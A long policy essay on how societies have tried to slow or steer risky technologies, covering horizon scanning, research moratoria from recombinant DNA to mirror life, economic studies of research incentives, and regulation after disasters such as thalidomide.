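Governments commission many scans. OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, a 2026 working paper, drew on 129 exercises that bodies ranging from government units to international initiatives carried out between 2020 and 2025. It reports that methods vary widely and that early signals are difficult to interpret, and it calls for robust standards so that scans inform policy. It is much harder to establish whether scanning has changed any decisions than to show that it is popular.

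Garnett and colleagues ran scans for a partnership of British government bodies, led by the environment department, from 2011 to 2014. They cite reviews of scanning in Britain, Australia and New Zealand that found the same obstacles. Scans did not fit the timing and priorities of decisions, officials struggled to use uncertain information, and few organisations evaluated the results or showed how to use them. Officials also expect evidence to come from sources such as scientific journals, but an early signal may come from a blog or a trade association.

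Their solution was to rate each signal for plausibility, importance and consequences for policy, and to keep the implausible ones in a database in case later evidence supported them. They also suggested using scans to test existing plans. Toronto, for example, planned to plant more trees to replace those lost to hotter weather, but did not plan for more frequent storms damaging the new trees. An official can test a plan this way without knowing how likely each signal is, which avoids much of the accuracy problem.

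Most claims of success come from the people who run the scans. Applied Ecologists Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), a post by the conservation scan's organisers, repeats a suggestion that the scan's grant might be the most effective that Britain's environmental research council ever made. Better evidence comes from the ten-year review, which found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of, and more involved in, most of the 2009 topics. But awareness of microplastics grew almost everywhere in those years, including among people who had never heard of the scan. The panel has a more direct route to government through its members, who in 2026 included staff from the Environment Agency and from the office that advises the British parliament on science.

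Health services have closer links between scanning and decisions. In England, scanners at Newcastle University send briefings on new technologies to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the health service should pay for them. The scanners time the briefings so that NICE can reach its decision at about the time regulators approve the product, according to *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment*, by Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues. This solves the timing problem, though NICE would probably have heard about many of the biggest new drugs anyway. Such arrangements are still unusual. Vogler (2022), in *Ready for the future?*, surveyed officials in 44 countries in and around Europe and found that only six countries had advanced scanning systems for medicines in 2019.

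## Have research moratoria worked?

When scientists or officials spot a possible danger, they can adopt a moratorium on the work. Herzog and Parson, who study environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined twelve moratoria, five of them from research and technology. The other seven came from diplomacy and covered matters such as whaling, nuclear tests and territorial claims in Antarctica.

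On their account, a moratorium mostly gives people time, and the result depends on whether they use it to study the risk, negotiate or just keep arguing. It is usually much easier to find out who stopped work and what they did next than whether stopping prevented any harm.

### Three reasons to halt something

Some moratoria pause an activity because it might do serious harm that nobody yet understands or can control. One laboratory achieves little by stopping while the others carry on, so they have to stop together. The halt must cover the dangerous work without blocking research into how dangerous it is. Outsiders also have to believe that the halt ended because someone dealt with the risk. Scientists in the field may support such a moratorium even if they think the fears are exaggerated, because stopping voluntarily can spare them harsher rules.

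Other moratoria arise from a conflict of principle. Opponents think an activity is wrong whatever its consequences, so studies of the risk seldom change their minds. They would prefer a ban but settle for a moratorium if they lack the votes. The International Whaling Commission stopped commercial whaling from 1986 and asked its scientists what catches would be sustainable. In 1990 the scientists reported that whalers could safely hunt some stocks, but the members kept the moratorium and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned. Such a moratorium can give opponents a partial victory, discourage violent tactics, or last until the dispute fades. Embryo research in the United States became somewhat less contentious once scientists could obtain similar stem cells without embryos.

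A moratorium can also help two sides reach an agreement by suspending something that one of them is tempted to do and that would wreck the talks. In the 1990s Mexico lacked the equipment to drill in the deepest part of the Gulf of Mexico and feared that American companies would drain oil reservoirs that crossed the border. In 1997 the United States said it would lease no tracts in the disputed area until the two countries agreed, and they signed a treaty in 2000. Such a moratorium has to treat the sides roughly equally and last long enough for them to reach a deal.

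Several of the twelve cases mixed these motives. Herzog and Parson found only two science cases that were purely about managing risk, recombinant DNA and virus research, and those two had very different outcomes.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In 1972 researchers published the first successful attempts to join DNA from different organisms. Other researchers worried that altered microbes might escape and make people ill. In July 1974 a committee of about a dozen eminent scientists, working for the US National Academy of Sciences, asked colleagues worldwide to put off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules spreading. Some researchers thought the danger too small to justify this, but all of them complied.

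In February 1975 scientists, lawyers, officials and journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level with precautions, many of them already standard in laboratories that handled dangerous germs. They also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which still had to be developed. Most of the work could then resume, though a minority thought this reckless. The conference kept experiments off limits if they used DNA from highly dangerous organisms or more than ten litres of culture.

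The NIH issued guidelines in 1976. They bound only scientists with federal funding, but the other federal research agencies and most private biotechnology companies adopted them too. The companies wanted to look responsible and to prevent stricter bills in Congress.

Within months the NIH began relaxing the guidelines, because evidence suggested that the scientists at Asilomar had overestimated the risks. Researchers have since done millions of these experiments, and Herzog and Parson report no hazardous incident. The case is therefore a good precedent for pausing and resuming research, though it is a poor test of whether a moratorium protects anyone. The moratorium seems to have held the field back only modestly. The FDA approved human insulin, the first drug made with the technique, in 1982.

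Two circumstances helped. The researchers were a small group who mostly knew each other, so few could have ignored the request without others noticing. They could also study the main danger, a leak from the laboratory, without the postponed experiments, so the halt, unlike a ban in Gans's model, did not stop them from learning.

The public had little influence at first. The NIH director insisted on public hearings over the objections of some scientists. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, went further and suspended the riskier experiments for several months while a board of local residents heard evidence. The residents decided the work could go ahead with some extra precautions. Their conclusion was much the same as the experts', but it carried more weight locally because they had no stake in the research.

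### Human cloning

In February 1997 a Scottish team announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Ten days later President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked private researchers to hold off while an advisory commission studied the issue. The biotechnology industry's trade group agreed immediately, and several scientific societies later adopted five-year moratoria.

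The commission had 90 days. Most public objections were moral. People worried about identity, manufacturing children and parents choosing traits. The commissioners could not agree on the ethics, so they based their case largely on the health risks to a cloned child and recommended a law suspending the practice for three to five years. This was an awkward foundation, because better science will probably reduce the health risks but not the moral objections.

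Congress never passed a law banning human cloning. In 1998, after one scientist said he would clone people before Congress could stop him, senators proposed making it a crime to create any human embryo by the method used to clone Dolly the sheep. Drug companies and medical organisations feared losing valuable research and helped defeat the bill. The FDA declared that nobody could legally attempt human cloning without its approval, and no one has challenged this in court. Several states passed their own bans.

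Mainstream scientists have kept to the five-year cloning moratorium long after it expired. A few people outside the mainstream said they had tried to clone people. Clonaid, a company tied to a religious sect, claimed to have produced 13 cloned children but never let anyone test them. Hank Greely, a law professor, wrote in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* that he could not recall any formal call for a cloning moratorium, though there had been several. The formal pledges may therefore have mattered less than low demand and near-universal disapproval among scientists.

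### Gain-of-function virus research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 teams in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between mammals. The altered virus might have started a pandemic if it had escaped. American and Dutch officials tried to limit publication, but both papers appeared in 2012.

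In January 2012, 39 leading influenza researchers suspended such work for 60 days, then extended the halt indefinitely. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research to the public, describe their safety measures and let governments review their policies. After several meetings on the subject, they resumed work early in 2013 in countries that had approved guidelines. At that point, the risk assessment the NIH had called for was still unfinished, and most countries had no specific rules. In *Nature*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson accused many of the researchers of "an academic exercise of self-justification".

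Herzog and Parson think the halt failed to calm anyone because the researchers treated public fear as the problem and kept control of the discussion. In 2014 several federal laboratories admitted serious safety lapses. That October the Obama administration stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked privately funded scientists to stop as well.

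The pause affected about two dozen projects. Some scientists objected that it held up routine studies for seasonal flu vaccines and work on MERS, which was then spreading, and the NIH later let 10 of the projects go ahead. Officials had expected the pause to last a year, but it lasted three. The NIH lifted it in December 2017, after the health department set up a panel to review risky proposals before they were funded. The panel reviewed only a handful over the next few years, which critics took as a sign that the definition of risky research was too narrow.

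The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it in the United States until the White House produced a new policy. Scientists who broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The White House missed its own 120-day deadline for the new policy, and thirteen years after the first voluntary halt, American officials were still deciding which experiments to stop.

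### Europe and genetically modified crops

In the 1990s, companies needed a risk assessment and approval at European level to sell a genetically modified crop in the European Union. The EU's scientific advisers consistently judged the crops safe, but by Herzog and Parson's count the European Commission approved only two in eight years. Public trust in the food industry was low after the mad cow crisis, and protesters repeatedly wrecked field trials. In June 1999 twelve governments, enough to block any approval, said they would suspend decisions until the EU had stricter rules on risk assessment, labelling and tracing.

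The EU passed those rules in 2001 and 2003 and resumed approvals in 2004. It denied that there had ever been a moratorium. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 a WTO panel found that there had been one and that it had caused undue delay.

The governments used the time to write rules, but this did not settle the argument. Many opponents distrusted the expert bodies, and some objected to the power of agricultural companies, an objection that no safety study could address. Because the EU denied that there was a moratorium, it could not set conditions for ending it. Herzog and Parson suggest that the delay helped by wearing both sides out until they would consider a compromise, and vandalism did decline. In 2015 the EU let each country ban cultivation, and more than half of them did.

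### Radioactive waste at sea

From the 1940s, several countries dumped radioactive waste in the ocean. A 1972 treaty, the London Convention, banned dumping the most dangerous kinds but allowed low-level waste, which is much bulkier. Greenpeace began a campaign against all radioactive dumping in 1978, and several countries joined to protect their coasts. In 1983 the parties to the treaty adopted a voluntary moratorium while experts assessed the risk.

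Not every country observed the moratorium on dumping. Britain intended to continue, but the seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. The Soviet Union dumped routinely while officially denying it, and in October 1993 Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons in the Sea of Japan. When Greenpeace accused Russia of breaking international law, the Russian environment minister replied that the moratorium was voluntary and that Russia had never joined it.

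The science did little to settle the matter either. The first assessment, in 1985, reached no conclusion about low-level waste, so the parties extended the moratorium indefinitely and set up a new panel. After six years, that panel found no evidence of significant harm but added general remarks about protecting the sea, and each side quoted the parts that supported its position. By then most governments had turned against dumping. Public pressure had made it difficult and had pushed some of them to find other ways to dispose of the waste. In November 1993, weeks after the Russian dumping, the parties turned the moratorium into a ban. Five countries abstained and none voted against. Russia at first said it would continue dumping, but changed its mind after Japan promised to help pay for a treatment plant, and formally accepted the ban in 2005.

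This ban could survive some cheating, unlike a ban on something that spreads by itself, because each country that stops dumping makes the sea a little cleaner. The case also shows the value of offering an alternative, since the Japanese money changed Russian policy faster than ten years of disapproval had.

### Babies with edited genes

Editing an embryo's genes changes every cell of the resulting child, who can pass the changes on. In 2015, as the cheap and precise editing method CRISPR spread, a group of scientists and lawyers, including organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference, urged researchers not to try this in patients yet. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society.

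In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who had worked largely in secret, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists almost everywhere condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Mainstream researchers had observed the restraint, but one scientist who did not was enough to produce the outcome it was meant to prevent.

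In 2019 a group of prominent scientists asked governments to adopt a formal moratorium for a fixed period. No worldwide agreement followed, but some countries tightened their laws. On 17 July 2026, Japan's parliament passed a law that bans implanting a genome-edited embryo in the womb of a human or an animal, with penalties of up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026). The law also covers embryos made from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells.

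Basic research remains legal, but scientists must send their plans to the government and wait 60 days before starting, and officials can order changes or stop the project. This follows the main lesson of the risk-management cases, which is to block the dangerous step while allowing research on it. The wait also lets the government learn about a project before it begins, a chance nobody outside He's circle had in 2018. In the parliamentary debate, a Communist member called for the people affected to take part in the process, according to the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (2026). The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that the science ministry was consulting until 30 November on changes to its research guidelines to fit the new law.

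Pressure to create gene-edited babies is growing. According to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*, gene therapy now treats patients with inherited diseases who may still pass the faulty gene to their children. In 2025, American start-ups began raising money to develop embryo editing. Cloning never had a comparable group of would-be customers, so the long lack of activity there is weak evidence that the norm against edited babies will last.

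### Mirror life

Mirror life, which appeared on the 2026 conservation list, would consist of mirror images of natural molecules. Mirror bacteria might evade immune systems, as well as the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns of potentially life-threatening infections in people, animals and plants. Doctors could in principle develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but probably could not protect every vulnerable species.

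In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They made this request much earlier in the technology's development than scientists had in the other cases. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

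People have little reason to resist a moratorium on mirror bacteria. The main suggested benefit is that the bacteria could manufacture mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting medicines, but WHO thinks chemists could make enough of these molecules without bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage. Several of the scientists who now oppose mirror bacteria once hoped to make them.

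Support has grown since 2024. Signatories at a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary made a similar appeal, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But these appeals are not enforceable. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to a list of subjects with potential for misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at a London think tank, was disappointed that nobody had put a moratorium in place immediately. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to define "red lines" well before the technology is feasible.

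It's hard to say where those lines should go. Mirror molecules are useful and carry little risk. Making a whole organism might be catastrophic, but by the time anyone was ready to make one, most of the knowledge would already be public. Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) describes how that knowledge could come from two ordinary fields, the chemistry of mirror molecules and the attempt to build a normal cell from scratch. Some scientists would therefore stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome, the machine that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a meeting at which the adviser Gérard Escher also favoured a few narrow limits over a broad framework that tried to anticipate every danger.

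In late 2026 there is broad agreement on the goal but none on how to enforce it. Ireland reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the EU, the United States and China had funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Under the 2024 appeal, compelling evidence of safety would end the halt, but the appeal does not specify who would judge that evidence. Others have started work on defences. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way of detecting mirror life. If such work continues while the halt holds, defences could be ready before anyone makes a mirror organism, as advocates of differential technology development want.

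### Who decides, and what they leave out

Scientists who work in a field usually know its dangers best, and others are more likely to comply when respected colleagues ask them to, but these scientists also have careers to protect. In the influenza case, the researchers themselves assessed the problem, ran much of the discussion and decided when to resume. Recombinant DNA researchers had a similar interest, but they let journalists watch, imposed burdensome precautions on themselves and handed the details to a public agency. Insider control seems to do the most damage when outsiders cannot see that the insiders have given anything up.

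Insiders also tend to concentrate on what they know how to measure. In the 1970s, scientists worried about misuse of the power to alter genes, but their precautions dealt with laboratory accidents. Herzog and Parson note the same omission in the virus debate, where the safety rules did little to stop someone from creating a dangerous virus on purpose. Leaving out the wider questions makes agreement quicker, and a conference that had tried to settle the ethics of genetic engineering in 1975 might have agreed on nothing. But those questions came back in later disputes over crops and embryos.

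Definitions also become outdated. Laws against cloning that named particular techniques became easy to avoid when scientists invented others. Broad definitions last longer but also cover harmless work, as vaccine researchers said the 2014 pause did. Regular review helps. The treaty on dumping provides for a review every 25 years, which is probably often enough for waste disposal but far too slow for genetics.

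The most serious doubt is whether moratoria can hold under strong commercial or military pressure, since most of these cases faced little of it. Cloned babies had few customers, mirror life has almost none, and only a small number of laboratories wanted to alter H5N1. Recombinant DNA is a partial exception because the scientific rewards were large, but the industry that soon grew out of it barely existed in 1974. Moratoria on nuclear testing did face military pressure. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, but the moratorium ended in 1961 as relations worsened. Voluntary moratoria from the 1990s lasted much longer, but by then the Cold War was over and governments had learned to check their weapons without exploding them. These cases are therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a field where companies or armies are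 racing, such as AI.

### The four tests

The timing of moratoria varied more than that of most kinds of rule. Scientists asked for limits on mirror life at least a decade before anyone could make it, and paused recombinant DNA research within two years of the first published experiments. The influenza researchers paused their work only after they had made the virus. The pause on dumping waste came some 40 years after dumping began, but it still succeeded, because countries had other places to put the waste and could switch without rebuilding an industry.

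How well a moratorium worked depended mainly on how many people could do the halted research and how much harm one of them could cause. The moratoria with the best records covered small groups that relied on the same funders, journals and colleagues. Even so, He Jiankui created gene-edited babies despite the risk to his reputation abroad. When a single violator can cause the harm, a voluntary halt is useful mainly as a step toward a law, and Japan took eight years after the babies' births to write one.

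The recombinant DNA moratorium delayed research by some months, and the field then grew quickly. The 2014 pause held up individual projects for longer, with some teams waiting three years, and it may have slowed work on MERS during an outbreak. Nobody has a good estimate of what European farmers lost by going without the crops, and the effect of funding limits on research output is also hard to measure.

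Moratoria have a clear advantage in coverage because scientists can adopt them before any regulator has authority, as they did in 1974, when no agency was responsible for recombinant DNA. But restrictions tied to funding don't reach researchers funded by other sources. The 2014 pause could only ask privately funded laboratories to cooperate, and the 2025 order had to call for a separate plan to deal with them. Only the recombinant DNA moratorium came close to portfolio governance, because scientists postponed the dangerous experiments partly to develop ways of containing them.

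## Can policy change which research gets done?

Governments can order scientists to stop a line of research through a moratorium, or they can leave scientists free to choose and change what each line of research costs or pays. Economists have studied these financial incentives more rigorously than moratoria, because governments often change them for one field but not for similar fields, which can then serve as a comparison.

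Grants and shared equipment lower the cost of research, and economists call them push policies. Patents and advance orders raise the reward for a successful invention, and are known as pull policies. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How to Impede Technological Progress*, points out that governments can also use both kinds of lever in reverse:

| | To speed research up | To slow research down |
|---|---|---|
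| Change its cost | Grants, subsidies | Limits on funding, stricter safety rules |
| Change its reward | Patents, advance orders | Carbon taxes, liability, bans on selling the result |

### Making research more expensive

In 1998 scientists found a way to grow human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any kind of tissue. Obtaining the cells meant destroying embryos, and in August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to existing cell lines (stocks of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory). Mouse cells had contaminated most of those lines, so they were of little use for treating patients. Researchers could still use private or state money to work on new lines, but had to keep that work physically separate from anything federal grants paid for.

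Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 founding papers in the field. They compared American citations with foreign ones, then made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also had its breakthrough in 1998, but the policy did not affect it. If the American share changed only in stem cell research, the policy was probably the cause.

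On this measure, American stem cell work was 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. It was lowest in 2003, at 40% of the level outside the United States. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Clancy reads the yearly estimates as showing a fall from about 80% of the baseline to 40%, and thinks American work may have returned to its earlier level by 2004.

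The government had not relaxed the limit by then, but scientists had found other money and partners. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, and it had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

The policy may not have caused the whole decline. American output was already about half the expected level in 2001, but papers take six months to a year to appear, so an August announcement cannot explain much of that shortfall. Furman and colleagues suspect that uncertainty after Bush's election had already discouraged researchers. If so, a field can slow down because researchers expect a restriction, even before one exists.

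Safety rules can also make research more time-consuming. In December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), suffered fatal burns while handling a highly flammable chemical. Prosecutors later charged her professor and the university's governing board. Safety inspections at UCLA rose from about 1,100 in 2008 to 4,500 in 2012, and other University of California campuses tightened their rules too.

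*Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) compared 512 of the university's experimental chemistry laboratories with 80 that did only theory or computing. After 2008, the experimental laboratories published about 3% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Only the most hazardous laboratories changed the type of research they did. Among 42 experimental laboratories at UCLA, the eight that had relied most on dangerous compounds published 1.17 fewer papers a year involving them than the others. Most of the decline was in flammable chemicals, and it faded after 2015. The eight also became warier of dangerous chemicals that nobody at UCLA had used before. Their total output did not detectably fall.

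Eight laboratories are a small sample, and fear of prosecution may have changed their behaviour as much as the rules did. But the results count against scientists' common complaint that safety rules hinder research.

### Making success pay less

The fall in medical implant patents that Gans cited began with Vitek, a jaw implant maker that went bankrupt in 1990 when its implants failed. Patients who could not collect from Vitek sued DuPont, the far richer company that had sold Vitek the raw material. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers in general, because implants earned them too little to justify the risk.

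*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines all implants except the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. Patenting of these other implants fell by 36% compared with other medical devices. Foreign companies had easier access to foreign suppliers and were much less affected, which suggests that the shortage of materials did more damage than any loss of demand for implants. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from these lawsuits, and patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year.

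Liability does not always have this effect. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a separate paper on medical devices, Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits did not slow companies' patenting and seemed to push them towards safer designs. The difference may be that a company sued over its own product can redesign it, whereas DuPont could not redesign Vitek's implants and had little to lose by leaving the market.

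During the Second World War, the US patent office removed almost all the reward for some inventions. If officials thought an application could help an enemy, they could order the inventor to keep it secret. The inventor then got no patent, could not publish the idea, and in most cases could sell it only to the government. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one in 25 applications, and lifted nearly all of them in November 1945.

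Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that the larger the share of a company's patent applications that officials had made secret during the Second World War, the less likely the company was to patent in the same fields afterwards, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also held back others who might have built on the ideas. A secrecy order on a patent filed in 1940 could last five years, while one on a patent filed in 1945 lasted only months. Among companies outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940.

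The orders kept sensitive ideas out of print. Words such as "radar" and "fission", which first appeared in secret patents, became more common in books only after 1945. Their effect on total invention is unknown, because the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Some companies may also have continued inventing without applying for patents.

### Where the work goes instead

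When a policy makes one kind of research harder, much of the effort moves to related research. The UCLA laboratories kept publishing, using safer or more familiar chemicals. Clancy describes a similar shift in the drug industry, citing a 2022 study by Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins. When cheap generic copies took over more of the market for a type of medicine, companies started fewer early trials of new compounds of that type and invested more in biologics, which are harder for generic manufacturers to copy.

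When a government blocks one line of research, it does not lose all the work that would have gone into it, because researchers can turn to other topics. Restrictions therefore sacrifice less research than they appear to, but their effect on safety depends on what researchers do instead. Safety improves if they switch from a flammable solvent to a harmless one, but not if they switch from one dangerous virus to another that the rule does not cover.

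Research effort does not always move to another area, though. At most 17% of the fall in implant patents came from companies switching to other devices, and the rest seems to have been a net loss of research. The implant makers had lost their materials, and many had no other products to fall back on. Gross also found that companies that had worked in only one field before the war were especially likely to stop patenting altogether, which fits this explanation.

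### Who stops and who carries on

Restrictions usually affect the leaders in a field less than everyone else. Over the whole period after 2001, stem cell output fell by about 33% at the 25 top-ranked American universities and by 46% at other institutions. Only the top universities had almost fully recovered within a few years. Wartime secrecy drove small companies (fewer than 20 patents before 1940) out of the affected fields but had no clear effect on large ones. In the drug study, companies that had recently launched many products of a given type did not detectably cut their early research when generics arrived.

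Leading universities and companies have more ways to get around obstacles to research. A rich university can raise money from donors to build a separate laboratory, and a large implant maker can afford the contracts and insurance that reassure a supplier. These resources only partly protected large implant makers, however, since patenting fell among implant companies of every size.

Restrictions seem to spare the best researchers, but it is less clear whether they also spare the best projects. Wartime secrecy mainly hurt moderately important ideas, while the most influential ones spread anyway. The most and least cited implant patents were hurt most. Generic competition reduced highly original and less original drug research by similar amounts.

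These patterns matter for safety because the leading group usually determines when a technology first appears. A funding limit that halves a field's output but leaves its three best laboratories untouched may delay a dangerous invention very little, but it could still reduce the chance of a mistake. In the earlier example of ten laboratories that might each wrongly release a dangerous organism, cutting the number to three would lower the chance of a release from 65% to 27%. Fewer laboratories are also easier to inspect. But if some of the other seven move to countries with looser rules, much of this benefit disappears.

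### Cleaner cars and cheaper solar panels

Clean energy is the best-known case of governments deliberately encouraging some technologies over others. Clancy reports that, across several studies, car makers fairly consistently develop more efficient cars when fuel becomes more expensive or governments set minimum standards for fuel economy. Higher fuel prices also lead to more invention in electric and hybrid cars and fewer patents on combustion engines, because they change which research is profitable. However, most of this evidence comes from changes in fuel prices rather than from carbon taxes, which countries have found hard to introduce.

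Policy can also encourage research on protective technologies. Galasso and Luo cite Finkelstein (2004), who studied three policies that made existing vaccines more profitable, including one that shielded manufacturers from lawsuits. The policies were associated with 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. But Clancy notes that higher profits encourage product development much more than the basic science behind it, so a reward may not help much if nobody yet understands how to make a vaccine.

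Solar power shows how long steering can take. Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for decades panels were too expensive for most uses other than satellites and remote sites. In 2000 Germany passed a law that guaranteed people who installed panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. This pull policy paid for electricity and left manufacturers to work out how to make cheaper panels.

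German electricity customers paid for this through a surcharge on their bills. In 2014 it was 6.24 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €220 a year before tax for a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours. The surcharge also supported wind and other renewable power, so only part of it paid for steering towards solar.

The money mattered because panels become cheaper as factories make more of them. Sandberg reports that the price falls 20% each time shipments double. At that rate, cutting the price by about 90% takes ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in shipments. If shipments double every two years, that takes 20 years, and somebody has to buy the expensive panels in the meantime. In 2024, 70 years after Bell Labs made its cell, solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity.

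It is hard to say how much of this the subsidies caused. Price and shipments affect each other, and Chinese manufacturers did much to bring costs down. Unlike the stem cell case, this one also has no comparison group, because panels trade on a world market and the subsidies affected every country. The case is good evidence that a government can support a chosen technology for long enough to make it cheap. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly that can happen, or whether officials can pick the right technology. Solar was an unusually easy choice, because people already knew it worked and was fairly safe.

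### Buying time for a defence

The stem cell results give a rough idea of how much a limit on one country's public funding might delay research. The shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 add up to just under three years of American output. American and foreign scientists had been producing similar amounts before the policy, so the world lost about 1.4 years of output, assuming that foreign scientists did not speed up to fill the gap.

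In the earlier example of a risky technology that arrives ten years before its defence, a delay of 1.4 years would lower the total chance of disaster from 9.6% to about 8.3%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because this estimate weights every paper equally even though the leading universities recovered first. A delay that short is useful only if the defence is already close, or if the government uses the time to speed it up.

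Supporting protective research has fewer of these problems, partly because leading laboratories have no reason to evade a grant. Researchers pushed out of risky work might also take up protective work if someone paid them to. A government could therefore limit risky research and fund protective research at the same time, though none of these studies examined that combination. Public support may take decades to produce a cheap and widely used technology, so it needs to begin well before the danger is obvious.

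Clancy argues that slowing research is also difficult because restrictions harm a small group who know exactly what they are losing, while the benefits are spread thinly across everyone else. Strict measures therefore attract strong opposition. Implant makers, for example, persuaded Congress to protect their suppliers. The restrictions that last long enough for economists to study may be the ones that researchers found easiest to tolerate. If so, a harsher policy could have a bigger effect than these studies suggest, but it would be harder to keep in place.

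Nobody has run a comparable study of a worldwide limit. The stem cell method depends on scientists in other countries remaining free to work, and a global rule would leave none. Researchers could instead compare the restricted field with other fields. But American scientists got around their limits mainly by working with colleagues abroad, which a global rule would prevent, so researchers could not use the American results to estimate how large the effect would be. Scientists around the world observed the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, but only briefly and with the intention of resuming.

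The studies also measure papers, patents and trials. None tracked both a dangerous technology and the defence against it to see whether a policy changed which came first, and none covered a peacetime field in which rival governments were racing for a military advantage.

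## How well have rules for single technologies worked?

Research funders can make a technology more or less likely to be developed, but the power to take a finished product off the market belongs to the regulators of single fields. Most of these regulators got that power after people had died.

| Disaster | Law that followed | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1937: an antibiotic syrup made with a toxic solvent killed 105 Americans | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Companies had to show that a drug was safe before selling it |
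| 1956: two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people | Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | One agency took charge of air safety and air traffic |
| 1961: doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects | Drug amendments, 1962 | Companies also had to show that a drug worked |
| Early 1970s: the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused serious infections and some deaths | Medical Device Amendments, 1976 | The riskiest devices needed approval before sale |

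The antibiotic's maker had dissolved it in a chemical related to antifreeze, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*.

A disaster also changes which laws can pass. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to lower drug prices had too little support to pass. According to *Orphans in the Market*, Congress passed a heavily revised version after the thalidomide disaster, without most of its measures on price competition. The main new requirement, proof that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide, because it was an effective sedative.

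Waiting for a disaster is especially costly with a material like asbestos, which stays in buildings for decades.

### Medicines since thalidomide

Companies sold thalidomide in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* reports that an Australian doctor, William McBride, noticed malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with a usual rate of 1.5%.

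The United States had not approved the drug by then because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, doubted that it was safe. The 1938 law let her refuse approval but gave her little time, since a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The law also put few limits on testing, so companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for trials, and these trials harmed a small number of American babies.

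The 1962 amendments closed both gaps by ending automatic approval and giving the FDA control over human trials. They also lengthened the average approval time, from about seven months in 1962 to 27 months in the period after 1967.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the cost. He used trends in prescriptions and spending on doctors to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), he estimated that the law had cut new drugs from 41 a year to 16. After allowing for ineffective drugs that patients no longer bought, he concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

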